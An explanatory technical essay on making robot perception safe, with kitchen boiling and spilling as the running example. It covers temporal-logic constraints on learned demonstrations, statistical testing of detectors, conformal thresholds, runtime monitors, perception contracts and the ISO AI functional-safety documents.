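People often know what causes a spill and can say so in a sentence, which needs no pictures of spills. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, add such sentences to a demonstration as logical rules. In their pouring task, a person steered a two-armed robot to tip rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The operator found it hard to judge the distance and often tipped the cup too early, so they added the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container":

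G(far(cup, container) → upright(cup)).

The arrow means "if … then". Here far and upright are limits on positions and angles, not detectors trained on images.

The method turns the formula into a number that is zero when the movement satisfies it and grows with the size of the violation. If the cup may tilt by at most 10°, a tilt of 14° gives a loss of 4 and a tilt of 8° gives 0. For "always", the program takes the largest loss over all time steps, and for "eventually" the smallest. It uses smooth approximations of both, so that it can calculate how each small change in the movement affects the result. The network then trains on

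distance from the demonstration + η × loss from the formula,

where η sets how much the rule matters compared with imitation.

On the real robot, the rule's loss fell from 0.083 to 0.004, while the distance from the demonstration rose from 0.003 to 0.029. The robot tipped the cup later, as intended. It also brought the cup close to the container sooner, which was harmless here but satisfies the rule without holding the cup steady for as long. Innes and Ramamoorthy measured how well the movement followed the rule and did not count spilled ducks, so the results don't show how much the rule reduced spilling.

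To help rules also hold when objects are in new positions, training includes a second search for small changes to the input that make the robot break the rule. The network then trains on those cases. In a drawing task where the path had to stay between two lines, this cut the rule's loss on unseen inputs from 0.0022 to 0.0002. The improvement was small for three other rules.

A rule about tilting works the same whatever the container holds, because it doesn't refer to what a spill looks like. It doesn't prevent spills with other causes, such as a level pot boiling over. It also depends on correct positions, so a robot that misjudges where the container is can follow the rule exactly and still pour onto the table.

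Innes and Ramamoorthy name learned predicates as a next step, and for boiling over a learned predicate would be useful. An engineer could define foam_near_rim(pot) as true when foam comes within 2 cm of the rim, and require the robot to turn down the burner whenever that happens:

G(foam_near_rim(pot) → F[0,1] low(burner)),

with the limit of one second chosen to suit the stove. Examples of this predicate are cheap, because someone can let the foam rise and cut the heat before anything spills. The engineer would still have to measure how fast foam rises at full heat, with milk and pasta water as well as plain water, since a margin that gives two seconds' warning for one may give none for another.

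## Testing a detector for safety-critical use

Before a robot boils water near people, someone has to measure how often its detectors are wrong in kitchens that weren't used for training. The measured error rate can depend heavily on the choice of test recordings. For example, Schenck and Fox's pouring network scored about four times as high on its training videos as on unfamiliar containers.

### What to keep out of training

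Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so dividing frames at random between training and testing puts near-copies of the training images into the test. It is better to divide them by kitchen, so that every recording from a test kitchen stays out of training. Test containers should also stay out of training, because the same steel pot can turn up in several kitchens.

Setting a threshold or choosing a prompt is also a form of training. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts for spilled(pot) on the same 60 spills, and each prompt would miss 5 per cent of spills in the long run. Each prompt has a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60, but if the prompts make independent errors, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will. The engineer would then report a perfect score for a prompt that misses 5 per cent of spills. The engineer can avoid this by choosing prompts and thresholds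 in one set of kitchens and running the final test in another. If the final test exposes a fault and the engineer fixes it, those recordings have become training data, and the next final test needs new ones.

The engineer should repeat the test whenever the camera, the model version or the prompt changes. Even small changes can matter, as when rewording "boiling water" changed CLIP's scores. To test a new prompt or model, the engineer can replay stored recordings instead of repeating the physical trials. Replacing or moving the camera requires new recordings.

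### Errors per predicate and per run

The two detectors fail in different ways, so the results should list misses and false alarms separately for each predicate. They should also count runs, since accuracy per frame is a poor guide to how many runs get the right verdict. For the boiling task, the engineer could report:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| boiling(pot) | Share of runs in which the detector reports boiling too early, and by how many seconds | Share of boils that it never reports, and the delay for the others |
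| spilled(pot) | Share of clean runs with at least one alarm | Share of spills that raise no alarm |
| Whole formula | Share of failed runs that get the verdict "success" | Share of successful runs that get the verdict "failure" |

The last row can't be worked out from the first two because errors can cancel out. If the water never boils but one detector reports that it did, and another falsely reports a spill in the same run, the verdict is still "failure", which is correct. A test of the verdict alone would count this run as a success, although both detectors were wrong.

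Testing on recordings also misses some errors. If a person controlled the burner in a recording, a false "boiling" at minute 4 doesn't affect the final verdict, because the water still boils at minute 6. A robot acting on the detector would have switched the burner off at minute 4. Some test runs must therefore let the robot act on its own detectors, with a thermometer and a person at the hob to establish when the water actually boils.

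### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a robot that spills in 1 run out of 200. Its detector catches 95 per cent of spills and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean runs. In 20,000 runs, the average result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean run | 199 | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| Total | 294 | 19,706 | 20,000 |

Of the 294 alarms, 95 (32 per cent) are real. A household that finds a dry hob after two out of three alarms may well start to ignore them. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only one silent run in about 3,900 contains a spill.

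Catching every spill would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 33 per cent, while cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent of clean runs would raise it to 83 per cent. The share also depends on how often the robot spills. In a test set where half the runs contain a spill, 99 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be real. An engineer who stages spills should therefore measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in the test, then combine them with the spill rate expected in use.

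### How many spills a test needs

If a detector misses each spill with probability p, it catches all of n independent spills with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. If a detector catches all 300 spills in a test, we can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is at most 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 spills with no misses. Nakamura and colleagues used 150 spill recordings for their filter, and a perfect score on that many would give a bound of 2 per cent. If the detector misses one spill, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a bound of 1 per cent then takes about 470 spills.

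Waiting for accidental spills is impractical. At 1 spill in 200 runs and ten minutes a run, collecting 300 spills would take 10,000 hours of boiling, and collecting 30,000 would take a million. If someone can stage a spill and dry the hob in ten minutes, those times drop to 50 and 5,000 hours. Tests on staged spills are a less reliable guide to how the detector will handle accidental ones, but there is little alternative.

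Whether a 1 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on the number of robots. If there is 1 spill in every 200 runs, that rate leaves one unnoticed spill in 20,000 runs. A family that boils one pot a day would have one unnoticed spill in about 55 years. If a manufacturer sold a million of these robots and each boiled one pot a day, there would be about 50 unnoticed spills a day.

This calculation assumes that the test results are independent. If the detector can't see clear water on dark glass, testing it on 300 spills on pale hobs won't reveal the problem. If the 300 spills come from ten kitchens, and whether the detector works depends mostly on the kitchen, the test gives closer to ten independent results than 300. Even if it detects all 300 spills, it could still fail in up to 26 per cent of kitchens. Thirty spills in each of ten kitchens are therefore much weaker evidence than one spill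 in each of 300 kitchens.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a detector's threshold from labelled runs so that its error rate has a known limit. It requires no assumption about how the detector's scores are distributed. For spilled(pot), the engineer could use it as follows:

1. Collect n runs that contain a spill and that played no part in training.
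2. For each run i, find sᵢ, the highest probability that the detector gives to any frame showing the puddle. The detector catches this spill at any threshold up to sᵢ.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, and let m be α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the m-th as the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the next spill is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. Only m of those places are below the threshold, so the detector misses the new spill with probability at most m/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 99 recorded spills, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score for α = 5 per cent and the lowest score for α = 1 per cent.

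The conformal figure of 1 per cent from 99 spills means something different from the 1 per cent miss rate supported by 300 spills. The conformal figure is an average over all the sets of 99 spills that the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 3 per cent. The 3 per cent limit is the 3/n rule applied to 99 spills.

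The limit also applies only to misses, not to false alarms. If one of the 99 puddles was almost invisible and scored 0.002, a permitted miss rate of 1 per cent would put the threshold at 0.002, and the detector would probably raise an alarm in nearly every clean run.

An engineer can limit false alarms in the same way, using clean runs, which are much easier to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this with successful runs. In its simplest version, each run's score is the highest failure score at any time in the run. The resulting threshold limits the probability that a new successful run raises even one false alarm. But with a single threshold, an engineer can't choose both error rates. If the limit on misses requires a threshold below 0.3 and the limit on false alarms requires one above 0.6, the engineer knows before deployment that the detector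 isn't good enough.

### A conformal monitor for a simulated car

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction in a runtime monitor, a program that checks a run against a formula during the run. Their predicates compare the current image with a reference image. An image encoder turns both images into vectors, and the predicate is true if the distance between the vectors is at most ε.

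Each calibration run contributes one distance, the largest among the frames in which the predicate is really true, which belongs to the frame that is hardest to recognise. With n runs, ε is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the monitor recognises every frame in which the predicate is true with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is stronger than G ¬spilled(pot) requires, since detecting one frame per spill is enough.

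In the main test, a simulated car drove 100 routes, of which 40 served for calibration and 60 for testing. With α = 10 per cent, 40 runs give k = 37. Kapoor and colleagues compared this threshold with the one that gave the best F1 on the calibration runs:

| Predicate | Recall, best-F1 threshold | Recall, conformal threshold | Precision, best-F1 threshold | Precision, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
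| At the goal | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| In the forbidden region | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

With the conformal threshold, the detector found more of the true frames for the goal than with the ordinary threshold, but also gave more false detections, as intended. For the forbidden region, where misses matter most, it found slightly fewer true frames. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the miss rate but doesn't guarantee fewer misses than another threshold would give. These figures don't test the guarantee directly, because they count frames, while the theorem is about the share of runs in which the monitor misses nothing.

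The figures for the combined condition, being at the goal and outside the forbidden region, are the same as those for the goal alone. The goal and the region don't overlap, so a car at the goal is always outside the region, and the combined score doesn't measure whether the monitor can recognise the region. A test of G ¬spilled(pot) would have the same weakness if the pot never spilled in any test run.

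Kapoor and colleagues also tested the method on five recordings of real robot arms, using the best-F1 threshold. The method reached an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision–language model from 2024. Five recordings are too few to estimate an error rate for safety purposes.

### A guarantee for a whole formula

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to complete formulas. The monitor estimates quantities such as distances from images and gives each condition a number that is positive if the condition holds and increases with the margin by which it holds. "And" and "always" take the smallest of these numbers, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. Taking the smallest or largest can't increase the maximum error. If every estimate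 is within 0.5 metres of its true value, the result for the whole formula is also within 0.5 metres of its true value. One calibration can therefore cover every formula built from the same conditions.

Hoxha and colleagues distinguish between a guarantee for all moments of a run at once and a guarantee for one moment chosen at random. Only the first is useful for the safety condition G ¬spilled(pot), because a single wrong second is enough to give it the wrong verdict. A monitor that is right at a random moment with probability 99 per cent can still be wrong for six seconds in every ten-minute run.

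### When the guarantee stops holding

Runs from a new kitchen aren't exchangeable with runs from the old ones. If the engineer calibrated the detector on pale hobs and the customer has a dark one, puddles there may score lower than any in the calibration set. The miss rate could then be as high as 100 per cent, and the engineer couldn't tell from the threshold. The guarantee extends to new kitchens only if the engineer samples kitchens from the same distribution as customers' kitchens and takes one score from each.

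A guarantee based on calibration runs also stops applying when the robot's behaviour changes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives a guarantee only for new runs of the policy that produced the calibration runs. If the engineer then trains the robot with the detector's output as a reward, the robot may learn to shake the pot, which it never did in the calibration runs.

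A policy can also react to the detector without any training. If the robot slows down whenever the spill score rises above 0.3, it moves differently than it did in the calibration runs, and its camera records different images. A monitor that only stops the robot at the first alarm weakens the false-alarm guarantee less, because the robot behaves as it did during calibration until that alarm. In other cases, the engineer has to recalibrate with the new behaviour, and repeat this if the new threshold changes the behaviour further.

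### Perception contracts

A conformal threshold limits how often the detector is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from those that cause a spill. With a perception contract, the engineer works out which perception errors the controller can tolerate and then checks whether the detector's errors stay within those limits.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates M(x) for each true state x. Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the perception system produces in state x under environmental conditions e, such as the lighting. The contract has two requirements:

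- Conformance: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state and every set of conditions that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the system stays safe whenever the controller receives estimates from M(x), even the worst ones.

The system is safe if both hold and it never leaves the states the contract covers. The second requirement involves no images, so existing mathematical methods can prove it.

A contract for a pot that might boil over could be written in terms of g, the true gap between the foam and the rim, and ĝ, the camera's estimate of that gap. The robot takes ten readings a second and turns the burner down at the first reading with ĝ ≤ 4 cm. Suppose the foam rises by at most 1 cm a second and stops rising within two seconds of that reading. It then stays in the pot if g was above 2 cm at that reading.

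At the previous reading, ĝ was above 4 cm. If ĝ is never more than E too high, g was above 4 − E at that moment, and it has fallen by at most 0.1 cm since. The pot is therefore safe if

4 − E − 0.1 ≥ 2, which means E ≤ 1.9 cm.

So the contract is ĝ ≤ g + 1.9 cm. It sets no limit on estimates that are too low, because these only turn the burner down early. But a camera that always reported a gap of zero would satisfy the contract, and the water would never boil. F boiling(pot) therefore also needs a limit on how far ĝ can fall below g.

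The permitted error can also depend on the state. When the foam is 15 cm below the rim, an estimate that is 5 cm too high does no harm. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) uses contracts whose error limit varies with the state, because a single worst-case limit can be too cautious. It also found that the contract depends on the environment, and computed a separate contract for each of five levels of fog. Steam would probably have a similar effect in a kitchen.

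Azran and colleagues proved a guarantee of similar form for RoVLaP, but it applies only if the vision–language model's errors are small enough, which somebody still has to check.

### A contract for landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres, and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into an estimate of the aircraft's position and angle. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

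The program samples states and lighting conditions and records the perception error in each. It then fits a region around the expected estimate, large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. If a share p̂ of n independent samples falls inside the region, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

Li and colleagues wanted a true share of at least 90 per cent, a gap of at most 1 percentage point and δ = 0.1 per cent. This takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

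The program then computes every path the aircraft could take under the contract. If some paths leave the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the worst errors, and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, all the computed paths stayed inside the boxes, and 92.4 per cent of the samples satisfied the contract.

Some of the conditions it removed were unexpected. In nearly normal light, the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network, while in dimmer light the same sun helped. In simulated landings, the results were:

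| Lighting | Landings | Stayed inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that the contract covers | 30 | 30 |
| Conditions that the program removed | 10 | 2 |

This is good evidence that the method can separate safe lighting from unsafe lighting, but weaker evidence that landing is safe under the contract. The proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but about 1.4 per cent of estimates in the 30 landings did not, or roughly 14 per landing. One landing also left the set of paths the program had computed, though it stayed inside the boxes. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to these flights, and the direct evidence is that all 30 landings succeeded. By the same calculation as for spills, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

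A second test, with a simulated racing drone, also shows a gap between what was proved and what happened in flight. Only 72.4 per cent of the samples satisfied the contract, yet all 20 flights in the permitted conditions were safe. In other conditions, 19 of 20 flights were unsafe. Li and colleagues also warn that the contract is meaningful only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

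*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) allows approximate contracts, because perception errors are partly random and requiring an exact contract would be too strict. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the contract while the system is running to find which true states could have produced the current estimate, then chooses an action for the riskiest of them. In the kitchen, a reading of 5 cm could mean a true gap as small as 3.1 cm, so the robot would act as if the gap were 3.1 cm.

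### Can anyone specify a spill in pixels?

Li and colleagues argue that a contract is useful because it gives engineers a precise requirement to test the perception software against and allows a proof about the whole system. A proof about the controller assumes that the perception error is within a given bound. The main objection is that nobody can prove this assumption for a network that detects puddles, because "spilled" has no formal definition in terms of pixels. The evidence for the bound is then a sample of images that people have labelled.

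Researchers who work on contracts accept much of this. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* says that safety analysis is hard because learned components lack specifications, and notes that engineers check conformance only on sampled data. Kapoor and colleagues go further and see a "fundamental mismatch" between robots' learned representations and the variables in logical formulas. They cite Seshia and colleagues (2018) for the view that writing specifications over such representations is still an open problem.

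Sakçak and colleagues define a specification as a finite description of a set for which a computer can readily check membership. By that definition, a trained spill detector is itself a specification over pixels, since it consists of finitely many numbers and gives an answer for any image. But it can't serve as the standard for its own test, and nobody has a second description that people could accept as correct without having to test it against examples as well.

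Kapoor and colleagues' reference images also require labels, because the thresholds for how close an image must be to a reference come from labelled runs. For the real robot arms, the labels came from the gripper. A reading above 0.5 counted as holding an object, so a gripper that had closed on nothing would presumably be labelled as holding one too.

The objection is weaker, though, for predicates whose true state can be measured. In the landing example, the simulator supplies the true position without anyone's judgment. The foam contract needs only the height of the foam, which an engineer can measure with a ruler. Even for spilled(pot), someone can wipe the hob with a dry cloth and weigh the cloth. In these cases the bound is computed from a sample of measurements, which removes disagreement between annotators but not sampling uncertainty.

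Proofs can also cover the pixels in narrow cases. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes how much each pixel can change when objects in a scene move or turn, then uses these limits to bound the controller's outputs and the system's future states. The method requires a known mapping from the state of the scene to the image, so a similar proof for spills would need a formula for how light reflects off every possible puddle.

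"Harmed" is much harder to detect than "spilled". A scald may not show for several minutes, and a camera can't see pain. Even a definition that referred to the world rather than to pixels would be controversial, and no instrument could settle the borderline cases. For a rule such as "never harm anyone", the objection seems right, because a bound on the detector's error would depend on whose judgments the engineer had collected.

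For a pot of water, however, the proof is useful even though it is conditional. It lets the engineer test whether the camera's estimate of the foam is at most 1.9 cm too high, instead of whether the robot lets the pot boil over. Boilovers are rare and messy to stage, but every boil with foam provides evidence about the estimate. The engineer should still count runs and kitchens instead of frames, because the formula for the landing contract assumes independent samples.

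### What safety standards ask for

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a machine. The most detailed recent document on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers dangerous behaviour caused by random hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in an AI component. If a detector overlooks a puddle on a dark hob although nothing is broken, that would be an output insufficiency.

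The document describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks. It includes requirements for conformity and a section on how to apply ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. A draft from August 2024 has sections on metrics and threshold design, on architectural measures, and on data. The published scope sets no maximum miss rate. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

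A kitchen robot is outside its scope. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is more general. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A technical report offers guidance and has no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. ISO and IEC are preparing a specification with nearly the same scope that does contain requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. It was still in development in 2026, when the comment period for a draft of its third part, which gives example applications, closed on 11 April.

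In the boiling task, an engineer could guard the AI-controlled machine with a conventional safety function, such as a drip tray under the hob with two electrodes that cut off the burner when water connects them. If the camera and the tray each miss 1 per cent of spills, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same spill only once in 10,000. Showing this for a camera alone would take 30,000 spills without a miss, whereas 300 staged spills could support the 1 per cent figure for both devices. The smaller test is enough only if the misses are independent. If steam covers the lens while water runs across the worktop, away from the tray, both devices miss the spill, so the engineer has to look for such shared causes before multiplying the two rates.
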